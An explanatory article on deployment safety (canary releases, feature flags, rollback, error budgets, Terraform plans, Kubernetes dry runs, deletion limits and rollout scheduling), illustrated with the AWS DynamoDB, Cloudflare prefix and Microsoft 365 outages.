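# Canary releases, feature flags and rollback in software deployment

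## How software changes reach users and why they cause outages

Engineers change large online services often, sometimes dozens of times a day, to fix bugs, close security holes, add features and adjust settings. They make these changes while customers are using the service, and any of them can break it. Canary releases, feature flags and rollback are ways to limit the damage when a change breaks something. In a canary release, operators apply a change to a small part of the system first and watch the effect before going further. A feature flag is a setting, read while the program runs, that turns a piece of behaviour on or off for chosen users or places. Rollback means returning software or its settings to an earlier version.

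*Production* is the live system that users depend on, as opposed to test copies. The *fleet* is all the machines or devices that run a piece of software, such as a search engine's servers in data centres or the phones that have an app installed. Cloud companies group their data centres into geographic *regions*, such as London or the eastern United States. *Configuration* is the settings and data that change how installed software behaves without replacing it, for example a timeout or a list of blocked addresses.

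### From an engineer's machine to the user

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants the checkout page to show an estimated delivery date. She writes the code and submits it to the shared repository, where a colleague reads it and asks for corrections. Automated unit tests then check single functions, such as whether an order placed late on Friday gets a date in the following week, and integration tests check that the new code works with the parts around it. A build system then turns the source code into a package that servers can run. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running services, advises putting few changes in each package, because this makes it easier to roll back when one of them is faulty.

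Many changes are then tested before they reach production machines. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new version at Meta first runs in a pre-production tier that receives shadowed traffic, meaning copies of real requests. Owners of simple services may skip this tier to save time. The next step is *deployment*, the installation of the new code on production machines. It starts with a small number of hosts or one small region and expands as confidence grows.

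None of this has changed what shoppers see, because the engineer wrapped her forty lines in a feature flag, and the flag is off. Turning it on is the *release*, when users experience the new behaviour. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* gives practical reasons to separate deployment from release. A marketing department may need a feature to be ready for a conference keynote but hidden until then. A phone app can ship with new functions turned off and download a small configuration file that turns them on. If a function causes problems, engineers can switch it off without building a new version of the app and getting it onto every user's phone.

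A month later, the shop's courier moves its collection time from five to eight in the evening, and somebody updates one number in a settings file. Nobody deploys new code, but every shopper's delivery date may change. A configuration change can affect users as much as new code does, which matters when counting the causes of outages.

The pace of deployment varies enormously. Google mentions twenty deployments in a day as an example of continuous deployment. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ING, a Dutch bank with more than 15,000 engineers, every change needs a ticket, a risk assessment and approval before a team may deploy it in an agreed time window. The product owner must accept the risk of any change going to production. Afterwards, the team closes the ticket as successful, successful with problems, failed or cancelled. Some of these steps are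 required by law. Since 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has obliged financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify their changes.

Both the fast and the slow checks miss some defects. KL and colleagues write that tests before merging catch a large fraction of defects, but that some appear only under production load, with production data, or in contact with the other live services that a program depends on. The delivery-date code might pass every test and still make the checkout extremely slow on the Saturday before Christmas, or fail on a kind of real address that nobody thought to include in the test data.

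### How many outages begin with a change

The best-known figure comes from the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which attributed roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. These changes included new configurations and new features, but also new types of user traffic, which Google did not deploy.

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of post-mortems, the written accounts that engineers produce after an outage, from 2010 to 2017. Installing new programs triggered 37% of the outages and pushing out new configuration triggered 31%, so Google's own rollouts triggered 68% in total. Shifts in user behaviour triggered 9%, and hardware 2%.

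Google classified the root causes of outages separately from their triggers. Software faults made up about 41% of root causes, failures of the development process 20%, and "complex system behaviors" 17%. A push can trigger an outage by exposing a *latent defect*, a fault already in production that has no effect until particular conditions arise. Some major outages happen without any single component failing, and *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to them.

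Engineers still quote the 70% figure, as Kapel and colleagues did in April 2026. Newer data do not replace it, because they measure different things. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on surveys of data-centre operators by the Uptime Institute, a research body for that industry. In February and March 2026, Uptime asked operators that had suffered a significant outage to pick up to three of the most common causes of such outages over the past three years. For network outages, 41% of 122 respondents picked a failure of configuration or change management. For outages of IT systems and software, 51% of 74 did. These are shares of respondents, who could each pick several causes, so they cannot be read as shares of outages. Uptime's category is also narrower than Google's. It covers a wrong setting or a mishandled change, while a bug in the software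 itself counts as a "firmware/software fault", which 53% picked. A faulty new release could plausibly be counted in either category.

Cisco ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet traffic, comes closer to Google's view. KL and colleagues cite its 2024 review as saying that configuration and deployment changes are the largest category of outage triggers across cloud providers, but they give no percentage. Dubie's Network World article on the firm's recap of 2025 also highlights how often behind-the-scenes configuration changes caused major disruptions.

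Other counts are much lower, or divide the causes differently. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 45% of operators named power as the primary cause of their data centre's latest serious outage. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf and a cable fault in London alongside outages at Microsoft and Cloudflare that began with a change. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* (2021) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority attributed 17% of almost 1,000 material incidents in 2019 to change activity, but a quarter of the high-severity ones. According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*, European regulators recorded 3,383 major incidents at financial firms in 2025 and named system failures and external events as the main drivers, though a system failure may or may not have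 started with a change.

The 70% figure is best read as applying only to Google. A software company with plenty of spare hardware probably does cause most of its own outages by changing things. The share of outages caused by changes looks much smaller for an operator of buildings and cables, or for a bank that also counts its suppliers' failures.

Kapel and colleagues found that about 2.4% of the 175,000 changes ING deployed between November 2022 and October 2023 triggered an incident in the bank's two most urgent classes. They counted any addition, modification or deletion affecting hardware, networks or software as a change. That is around 4,000 incident-triggering changes, or eleven a day, and the real number may be higher because the count includes only changes that someone linked to an incident in its ticket. King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* that firms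 in the British regulator's sample averaged 35,000 production changes each in 2019 (about a fifth of ING's yearly number), and that major changes led to more incidents than lesser ones.

### Error budgets

Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues against the instinct to make fewer changes after an outage, because slowing down makes later breakage more likely. Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, similarly argues that a system nobody changes eventually stops working. For example, security certificates expire on a fixed date, and if nobody renews them, legitimate users can no longer get in. Hochstein also considers uncommon changes more dangerous than routine ones, because engineers have weaker tools for them and less practice.

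Development and operations departments used to fight over software changes. Developers wanted to launch features, while operations staff, who were on call for problems, wanted the system left alone. According to Google, operations added review gates for launches, and developers avoided them by calling fewer changes "launches" and more of them "flag flips" or "incremental updates". Google's alternative was *site reliability engineering* (SRE), which began in 2003 when the company put a software engineer in charge of a seven-person operations team. SRE treats running a service as an engineering problem and uses an agreed number to decide how fast changes can be released.

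The number is a *service level objective* (SLO), a target for some measured quality of the service, such as the share of time it is available. The *error budget* is one minus the target. With a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days (43,200 minutes), the service can be completely down for about 43 minutes and still meet its objective. At 99.99%, the allowance falls to just over four minutes. Developers may use the budget for whatever risks they like, and they mostly use it for launches. Once it runs out, SRE can stop releases for the rest of the quarter. Google admits that product teams might not embrace this rule unless management imposes it.

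Google rejects 100% availability as a target for almost everything except devices such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Users reach a service through their own laptops, home wifi and internet providers, which together fail far more often than a service with 99.999% availability, so they would never notice an improvement from 99.999% to 100%.

### What a bad change costs

Error budgets make it possible to put a rough price on a bad change:

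**damage ≈ share of users exposed × how badly it affects them × time until someone detects and undoes it**

Google gives the example of a release that makes 20% of requests fail. If engineers deploy it everywhere at once, it uses up the 43-minute budget in 3.6 hours. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 20% × 5% = 1%, and the same budget lasts 72 hours. This calculation assumes even load and covers only availability, so it leaves out harm that error rates don't measure, such as a leak of customers' data.

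Much of deployment practice aims to limit the first factor, which engineers often call the *blast radius*. A *staged rollout* releases a change to increasingly large parts of the fleet or user base, with a check between stages. A feature flag can confine new behaviour to chosen users. Operators can also divide a service into *cells*, self-contained copies that each serve only some customers, so that a fault in one cell doesn't spread to the others.

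The *canary* is the small part of production that gets a change first. The name comes from the birds miners took underground because they succumb to dangerous gases sooner than people do. At Google the word came to mean the first stages of a rollout. Engineers would install a new server program on a few machines in one data centre and observe it for a set period, then do the same with all the machines there before installing it worldwide. Google built this process into many of its internal tools for installing software and changing configuration files, so that the tools automatically rolled back a new program if it crashed or misbehaved under observation. By 2016 its reliability engineers were recommending progressive rollouts, quick detection and safe rollback as a set, all automated because people tire of repetitive tasks and stop paying attention. The later workbook defined canarying more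 strictly as a partial and time-limited deployment together with its evaluation, in which the part of production still on the old version serves as the *control*.

The second factor, severity, depends more on how engineers build the change. They can have the old code take over when the new code fails, or add a *kill switch* that quickly disables one feature and leaves the rest of the service running. They can also catch problems before anyone is exposed by using a *dry run*, in which the system reports what a change would do without doing it. For example, a reviewer may see that a clean-up job would delete every record instead of only the unused ones, and stop it.

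The time a faulty change affects users consists of the time to detect it and the time to undo it. Comparing the canary with the control shortens detection, and so does a well-chosen *bake time*, the wait between stages that gives problems a chance to appear. Some problems take longer to appear than any reasonable wait. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research literature, cites a study by He and colleagues of 256 incidents in four large systems, in which 37.87% of the faulty changes had weakened the system's tolerance of later faults. Ordinary monitoring after a change misses this damage because the fault that reveals it may occur much later.

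A smaller canary exposes fewer users to faults but produces less evidence of them. The 1% overall error rate in Google's example could be mistaken for background noise unless engineers measure the canary separately. A longer bake time catches more slow-developing faults, but at Meta it delays other deployments queued behind the one under observation.

Engineers can undo a bad change quickly if they can flip a feature flag or reinstall the last version known to work. This restores the program but not the data the change altered. If the new code deleted customers' records or charged their cards twice, a rollback may stop the errors within minutes, but the harm continues until someone restores the records and refunds the money.

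## Previewing a change before it is applied

Since a rollback cannot bring back deleted records, engineers try to find out what a change will do before it is applied to production. In a *plan-then-apply* workflow, a tool lists the changes it will make, someone reviews them, and the tool then makes them.

### Plan and apply in Terraform

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and alters what a firm rents from a cloud provider, such as servers, databases and networks. These are called *resources* in Terraform. Engineers describe the infrastructure they want in text files, and Terraform works out which changes would produce it. This practice is called *infrastructure as code*. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) put Terraform's market share at 62% in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*.

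Yang and colleagues distinguish three versions of the infrastructure. The engineers' files hold the desired state. A separate file holds the recorded state, which lists the resources Terraform manages and their attributes when it last checked them. The real state is whatever exists at the cloud provider. The provider keeps no central list, so a tool can query a server only if it already has a record of it, and without the recorded state Terraform could only create resources.

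A typical run has five steps, which HashiCorp describes in *terraform plan command* and *Create a Terraform plan*:

1. Terraform looks up every resource in its record and updates the attributes that have changed.
2. It compares the result with the engineers' files.
3. It lists the actions that would make the two match: create, update in place, or destroy. The engineer saves this list as a plan file.
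4. A colleague reads the plan, or a script checks it.
5. Terraform applies the saved plan and performs only the actions listed there.

Terraform applies a saved plan without an approval prompt, so the review has to happen before step 5. Without a saved plan, the apply command computes a new one and waits for the engineer to enter "yes".

Suppose the online shop's security team wants the orders database encrypted. An engineer adds one line to a file, `storage_encrypted = true`, and asks for a plan. Shortened, it might look like this:

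```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ id                = "db-orders-1" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means "destroy, then create". Terraform's plug-in for Amazon Web Services (AWS) cannot switch on encryption for an existing database, so it deletes the database and creates an empty, encrypted one. A hurried reader who sees one added and one destroyed may not realize that the shop would lose its orders unless somebody had made a copy. A user reported this problem in the forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. AWS's own infrastructure tool, CloudFormation, also replaces a database after certain edits, and AWS strongly recommends taking a snapshot first.

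A reviewer who knows the notation would spot the replacement from `-/+` or "forces replacement". A script can also catch it, because Terraform can export the plan in a machine-readable format, which would list this database's actions as `["delete","create"]`. In *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?*, someone replying to ooh recommends a script that blocks any plan with a "delete" action on a database. They prefer running Terraform with credentials that have no permission to delete databases, so that AWS refuses the request even if everyone forgets the script. Their last choice is `prevent_destroy`, a setting in the Terraform files that makes planning fail if the resource would be destroyed. This setting stopped the encryption plan in the forum thread, but anyone editing the files can remove it by accident.

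### Dry runs in Kubernetes and in databases

Kubernetes runs packaged programs across many machines. Engineers send descriptions of what they want, called objects, to its *API server*, which stores them. Programs called *controllers* then read the stored objects and do the work, such as starting a copy of the checkout service.

A *client-side* dry run happens on the engineer's computer, which prints the object it would have sent to the server. This can expose a badly formed file, but it misses checks that only the server makes. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) gives the example of custom resource names, which only the server validates.

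In a *server-side* dry run, the API server handles the request almost as if it were real. It fills in missing fields with defaults, validates the object and passes it through *admission controllers*, plug-ins that can alter a request or reject it, for instance because a team has used up its quota. It then returns the finished object without storing it. Some admission controllers have side effects, and companies can add their own controllers by connecting outside programs. According to the Kubernetes design document *KEP-576*, the server therefore rejects a dry run if it would involve an outside program that has not declared support for dry runs.

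A server-side dry run stores nothing, so the controllers have nothing to act on. The Knative project, a Kubernetes add-on, warns that no programs start and the server contacts no external systems during the dry run. A request to run version 2.4 of the checkout service can therefore pass even if nobody has uploaded that version. The dry run shows that Kubernetes would accept the request, but it doesn't show that the service would work.

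With a database, an engineer can run the actual change and then undo it. Most relational databases group commands into *transactions*, which become permanent only when the user commits them. For example, the engineer opens a transaction, runs a command to delete unused customer accounts, checks the number of rows affected, and cancels the transaction. If the count is two million when she expected four thousand, she has found the mistake without losing any data.

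This is a stronger test than either Kubernetes dry run, since the command runs on real data and the database enforces most of its rules, such as forbidding an order without a customer. But it doesn't check rules that it postpones until the commit. The affected rows also stay locked until she cancels, so a large trial deletion can delay customers. Cancelling does not recall a message that the database has already sent to another system. Some changes cannot be tried this way. For example, MySQL, a widely used database, automatically commits when someone adds a column to a table.

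### What a plan leaves out

A Terraform plan gives a weaker guarantee than running a change in a transaction and then abandoning it, because Terraform predicts the effect of the change without making it. HashiCorp's developer documentation, *resource instance change lifecycle*, describes the purpose of planning as predicting the "approximate effect" of applying.

Some values do not exist yet when Terraform makes the plan. The cloud provider assigns a new database its address only after creating it, so the plan shows the address as "(known after apply)". An unknown value can also make the plan list a change that will not happen. Suppose the orders database takes its username from a password store, and an engineer adds a label to the store's entry. Terraform may then put off reading the username until the apply step. Because the username might have changed, and a changed username forces replacement,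 the plan proposes to destroy the database. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* confirms that plans can list such changes for similar reasons.

Unknown values also make plans long. In the forum thread *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, a developer changed one setting on a database cluster and got a plan with about fifty "(known after apply)" entries. An older version of the plug-in had shown only the changed setting. Someone replied that the longer output was the cautious choice, since the plug-in cannot be sure that the other values will stay the same. That reasoning is sound, but a person who sees fifty harmless entries every day for a month may well stop reading them closely and miss an important one.

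Filtering reduces the number of alerts but can miss important changes. *Demo* (2026), a paper on a tool called tfdrift, describes a test in which 62 changes were made to cloud resources outside Terraform. Eight affected security and 34 were routine adjustments to the number of machines. An ordinary plan flagged all 62 alike. Ranking them by severity cut the alerts to 17 but missed one of the eight security changes.

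Changes made outside Terraform are common. Engineers told Yang and colleagues that they bypass it during incidents, when using the provider's console is faster than editing files. If nobody copies the emergency fix into the files afterwards, the next plan will propose to undo it. Terraform used to report every outside change it found, but according to IBM, newer versions report only those related to the changes in the current plan. If an engineer created a new resource by hand, Terraform has no record of it and leaves it out of the plan.

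Cloud providers also enforce rules that Terraform does not check. Microsoft's cloud, for example, requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that found more than 500 such rules by analyzing public Terraform projects and running test deployments. The tool then identified over 200 projects that broke them. Terraform accepts configurations that break these rules, and the error appears only during the apply step, when part of the infrastructure may already have changed.

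The planning software can also have bugs. Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines* that a wrongly computed difference can remove critical infrastructure without any error message.

### When the plan is out of date

A plan can go out of date before it is applied, especially if a colleague has to review it first. Terraform guards against this with a serial number that goes up whenever its record of the infrastructure changes. A reply to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each saved plan contains the serial number of the record it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the latest record has a different one. Terraform also locks the record while it works, so that two runs do not interfere with each other. But if somebody changes a server by hand after the plan is saved, Terraform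 does not treat the plan as stale, because the serial number tracks only Terraform's own record.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes how an outdated plan started one of the largest outages of 2025. DynamoDB is Amazon's database service, and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS entries automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

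Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. It then applied the plan to DynamoDB's *endpoints*, the names at which programs can reach the service, one at a time. On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor passed this check and then spent an unusually long time retrying several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint. By the time the slow Enactor reached the main endpoint for Northern Virginia, its check was out of date, and it overwrote the new plan with its old one.

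By then, the faster Enactor had started a clean-up that deletes very old plans. The clean-up deleted the plan that the slow Enactor had just applied, because that plan was many generations out of date. This removed every address for the main endpoint, so programs that looked up DynamoDB got an empty answer. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

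New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, and other AWS services were affected until the following afternoon. Each Enactor wrote its changes in a transaction, which ensured that an endpoint received one complete plan but not that the plan was current. Checking the plan's age again at each write, as part of the same transaction, would have stopped the slow Enactor from applying an old plan. A check in the clean-up could also have prevented it from deleting any plan still in use. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

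### Limits on how much a change may touch

A limit on the number of objects that a single operation may delete or alter works as a safeguard even when nobody understands what a change will do. An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, shows what such a limit could achieve.

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called *prefixes*. Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will accept traffic for these prefixes, and if it withdraws an announcement, the customer's services can become unreachable. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. Cloudflare wanted to automate this risky work as part of a programme to prevent outages (Tuber and Trumic, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, 2026). Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) also notes the irony of that aim.

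The new clean-up job was supposed to query Cloudflare's address database for prefixes awaiting deletion, but its request included the option `pending_delete` without a value. The server treated the empty value as if the option were missing and returned all 4,306 customer prefixes. The job treated all of them as due for deletion and began deleting them at 17:56 UTC. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total.

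Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not a job that deletes prefixes on its own, and its test data was not realistic enough to reveal the fault. A dry run against the production database would have listed 4,306 prefixes to delete, which a reviewer could hardly have missed.

If Cloudflare had used the rule "stop if more than 1% of objects would be deleted", the limit would have been 43 of the 4,306 prefixes. A job that checked the length of its list before starting would have found all the prefixes on it and deleted none. A job that only counted deletions as it went would have stopped after 43, which would have taken about two minutes at the average pace of 22 a minute, and some 96% of the affected prefixes would have stayed online. Cloudflare's staff did not begin to respond until 18:13.

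| | Prefixes withdrawn | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | about 1,100 | 25% |
| 1% limit, counted during the run | 43 | 1% |
| 1% limit, checked before the run | 0 | 0% |

Many customers could restore their prefixes themselves through Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 prefixes had also lost settings, which engineers did not finish restoring until 23:03. Laravel (2026) found its prefixes locked in a "Withdrawn" state, and its hosting service was down for about three hours and 15 minutes.

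A percentage limit should apply over a period such as a day, because if the job works in batches of 20 and the count restarts with each batch, the count never reaches 43. In a system with 50 objects, 1% is less than one object, so the rule would block every deletion. Large deletions are sometimes legitimate, for example when a big customer leaves, so somebody must be able to approve an exception.

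After the outage, Cloudflare planned a "circuit breaker" that halts changes when prefixes are disappearing too quickly or too broadly. Cloudflare has since announced in its *post mortem* collection that it completed the wider programme, including safer configuration changes. AWS planned a similar limit after the DynamoDB outage, when faulty health checks caused load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, to take working machines out of service. AWS decided to cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

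Counting objects does not help when a single object is critical. The shop's encryption plan would delete one resource out of perhaps several hundred, and the DynamoDB clean-up emptied one DNS record out of hundreds of thousands, so a 1% limit would have allowed both. Preventing them requires rules about particular objects, such as never deleting a production database automatically and never leaving a live endpoint without an address.

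## Choosing the stages of a rollout

Although a preview can reveal that a change would delete a database, engineers learn only in production how new code behaves when thousands of customers use it at once. They limit the risk by choosing which customers get the new version first, how many follow, and how quickly.

### Rolling, blue/green and canary deployment

Suppose the online shop runs its checkout on 12 servers. Installing a new version takes each server out of service for ten minutes.

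In a *rolling deployment*, engineers replace the old version in batches. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes a typical batch as at most 33% of the machines, so the shop would update four servers at a time and finish in half an hour. This method needs no extra machines, but during each batch the other eight servers each carry 50% more traffic than usual. To undo the change, engineers go through the servers in batches again, which can take another half hour.

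In a *blue/green deployment*, the shop keeps two identical sets of servers. Customers use the blue set while engineers install and test the new version on the green one, and then the engineers switch all traffic to green. If something goes wrong, they can switch back almost immediately. The shop must pay for 24 servers during the change, and every customer gets the new version at once, so a fault affects all of them until somebody switches back.

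In a *canary deployment*, the shop puts the new version on one server, which handles about 8% of the traffic, and compares that server with the other 11. If the new version does badly, engineers stop sending traffic to that server. If it does well, they update the rest, usually in batches.

| | Machines | Time to undo | Time with both versions serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 12, with 8 carrying the load during installation | up to half an hour | minutes |
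| Blue/green | 24 | seconds, while the old set is still running | almost none |
| Canary on one server | 12 | seconds, until the other servers get the change | as long as the canary runs, often hours or days |

Running two versions together can cause faults that neither version has alone. For example, the new checkout page might send a delivery date with the order. A customer could load that page from a new server, and her order could then go to an old server, which rejects it because it can't process the date. Engineers therefore have to write each version to work alongside the previous one.

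The shop can combine these methods. With blue and green sets of servers, it can send 5% of its traffic to green for a day before moving the rest. This gives it a canary release and a quick rollback, but it has to pay for the second set of servers for longer.

### Who goes first

Microsoft tries changes on its own staff before releasing them to customers. It calls the group that receives a change at each stage a *ring*. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes the company's usual order: a test ring with no customer data, then a ring of Microsoft users only, and finally production. Changes pass through five rings over several days.

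Employees are a convenient first group because they can report problems directly and won't move to a competitor. But they all work for one company and use similar devices and settings, so they miss faults that only a hospital or a school would run into.

Customers on a free plan are another option. They usually have less to lose from a failure, and there are often enough of them to produce plenty of evidence. However, they don't use the paid features, so a bug in the shop's invoices for business accounts would go unnoticed at this stage.

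Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its rollouts by machine and place instead. It describes a series of *waves*, groups of machines that get larger as the rollout goes on. Each wave begins with a *one-box* stage, in which a single server or container (a packaged copy of the program) gets the new code. The box may be in one region, one *availability zone* (a separate group of data centres within a region) or one cell. A rolling deployment then updates the rest of the wave. The early waves handle few requests, and engineers gain confidence in the change there before it reaches busier places.

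A service in 15 regions could roll out a release in waves of one, two, four and eight regions. If each region has 200 servers, the first server to receive the release is one of 3,000. At one wave a day, the rollout takes four days, compared with 15 days at one region a day.

Repeating the one-box stage in each region makes sense because regions differ in hardware, settings and customers. A version that worked in London might mishandle Japanese addresses, and it is better to discover this on one server in Tokyo than on 200.

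The order of regions also matters because customers use one region as a backup for another. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Brooker calculates that a server that is down for one month a year is available about 92% of the time. Two such servers, either of which can do the whole job, are available 99.3% of the time if they fail independently, but only 92% if they always fail together. Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote the company's internal guidance on deployment speed around 2015, considers software deployments one of the main causes of simultaneous failure. A customer who pays for both London and Frankfurt has no working backup if a bad version reaches both on the same afternoon. This could happen in a wave of eight regions, though by then the change would already have run in seven others.

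Stages give no protection if the deployment software doesn't follow them. In the Microsoft outage that TechRadar covered, a latent defect stopped the deployment system from correctly reading where a change should go, so it sent the change to all the rings at once.

### How long to wait, and what to wait for

Brooker argues that engineers wait between stages because they assume that problems take some time to show up after deployment, and that this time is short enough for the wait to catch a good share of them. Brooker thinks the first assumption is sound, because testing usually removes the trivial problems and leaves the subtle ones.

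Brooker is less sure about the second. If a fault depends on customer behaviour or data that exists only in production, it will probably appear fairly soon. Subtler faults may take longer to appear than anyone is willing to wait. His example is a long outage at Roblox, an online gaming platform, where a design problem had lain dormant for a long time. He adds that waiting is a waste of time unless engineers watch for signs of trouble.

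It's also unclear how to measure the wait. If the shop installs a new version at two in the morning, four hours may pass with hardly any orders. Software usually fails because of the work it does, so Brooker considers counting requests the obvious alternative to counting hours. But engineers learn little about refunds from 100,000 visits to the home page. They have to specify in advance which requests they need to see, which they may not know.

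Google advises running the canary long enough to receive a representative sample of traffic. A service that handles similar requests needs a smaller sample than one with many functions. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night will probably not reveal them. Some measurements, such as queue length, take longer to give a clear signal than a count of failed requests.

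A good rule for moving on therefore includes several conditions. The shop might require that the canary has:

- run for at least 24 hours, including the evening peak
- handled at least 100,000 requests, including 500 orders and 50 refunds
- done no worse than the old version on errors and speed, which takes some statistics to judge
- left nobody on the team with an unexplained alarm.

If the canary has handled only 12 refunds after 24 hours, the rollout should stay at its current stage. Advancing it because the time has run out would mean counting a lack of evidence as evidence that the change works.

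Someone also has to be available to undo the change, which is why many teams don't deploy on Fridays. Critics argue that a team afraid of Friday deployments has weak tests or tools and should fix those. Brooker finds both positions reasonable. A Friday ban spares people's weekends and avoids slow repairs, but it can hide a problem that makes deployments risky on every other day too.

### Two schedules compared

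In Google's example, limiting a faulty release to a 5% canary cuts the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%. The total number of failures also depends on how long the fault lasts and how far the rollout has progressed when the fault appears.

Suppose the shop receives a million requests an hour, spread evenly, and its engineers need 30 minutes from the first failure to undo a release. The shop receives 500,000 requests in that time. If the faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles, 100,000 requests fail when it receives all the traffic, but only 5,000 fail when it receives 5%.

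The shop is considering two schedules:

- **Fast:** 5% of traffic for an hour, 25% for an hour, then everyone.
- **Slow:** 1% for a day, 5% for a day, 25% for a day, then everyone.

| | All at once | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to full rollout | none | 2 hours | 72 hours |
| Failed requests if the fault appears immediately | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Failed requests if it appears after 10 hours | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
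| Failed requests if it appears after 3 months | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the fault appears immediately, the fast schedule prevents 95% of the failures, and the slow one prevents only another 4,000 failed requests. The slow schedule is much better when the fault takes ten hours to appear, because the fast rollout has reached everyone by then. A fault might take that long if it affects customers only during the evening stock update. Neither schedule helps with a fault that appears after three months, which is Brooker's point about waiting.

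These figures assume that engineers notice the fault equally quickly at every stage. If a service gets a million requests an hour, a 1% canary receives 10,000 and fails 2,000 of them, which is hard to overlook. If a service gets 1,000 requests an hour, the canary receives only ten and fails two. Engineers might then need hours to be sure that anything was wrong, so a small service needs to send a larger percentage of its traffic to the canary in the first stage.

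### What a slow rollout costs

Most releases are meant to improve something, and a slow rollout delays the improvement. Suppose the new version works well and fixes a bug that makes 1% of requests fail in the old version. On the fast schedule, the old version handles 95% of traffic for an hour and 75% for another hour, so about 17,000 requests fail before everyone has the fix. On the slow schedule, about 646,000 fail.

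The 629,000 difference is more than six times the 99,000 requests that the slow schedule saved in the ten-hour case. Even a bug affecting 0.16% of requests would cancel that saving. The delay also harms the shop whenever a release contains such a fix, but it helps only when a release has a fault that appears during the extra time.

Delay can be much worse when the update fixes a security hole. Brooker notes that an attacker may learn about a flaw at the same time as the company does. On the slow schedule, the old version would still be handling three quarters of the shop's traffic on the third day. Some companies therefore release urgent security updates by a faster route, but these faster releases have also caused outages.

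Changes also pile up behind a slow rollout. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements and make the system's state hard to track. If a team finishes ten changes a day and each rollout takes three days, the next release will contain 30 changes. If one of them is faulty, engineers have to search through all 30 to find it, and rolling back the release also removes the 29 good changes. With two-hour rollouts, the same team could release three times a day with three or four changes in each.

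A team can choose between such schedules by looking at its own history. Brooker recommends basing the wait on how long it has taken to detect and react to real problems in production, and on what customers expect. Google suggests using the results of past canaries instead of hypothetical worst cases. If nearly all the shop's past faults appeared within four hours, waiting three days would catch few more. But if several appeared only at the weekend, when customers shop differently, a rollout that ends on Thursday is too short.

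### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. Teams, SharePoint and other Microsoft 365 services also had problems. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 the next day, according to Microsoft's final report as cited in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

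Connections to Exchange Online pass through gateway servers. In July, Microsoft updated the software on these servers to fix an earlier problem. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes Microsoft's preliminary report, says the update went through the company's staged process over several weeks without any sign of trouble. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months.

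The update contained a latent defect that caused *lock contention*. When several processes share a piece of data, a lock lets one of them use it while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many processes on the gateway servers were waiting for the same locks that the servers stopped responding. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), this happened on newer servers with many processor cores. More cores let more processes run at once and compete for the same lock.

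Microsoft's tests missed the defect because the company had run its load tests only on older, weaker machines and with traffic that differed from real traffic. Other Windows users could not have found the problem first. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) states that the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and absent from standard Windows.

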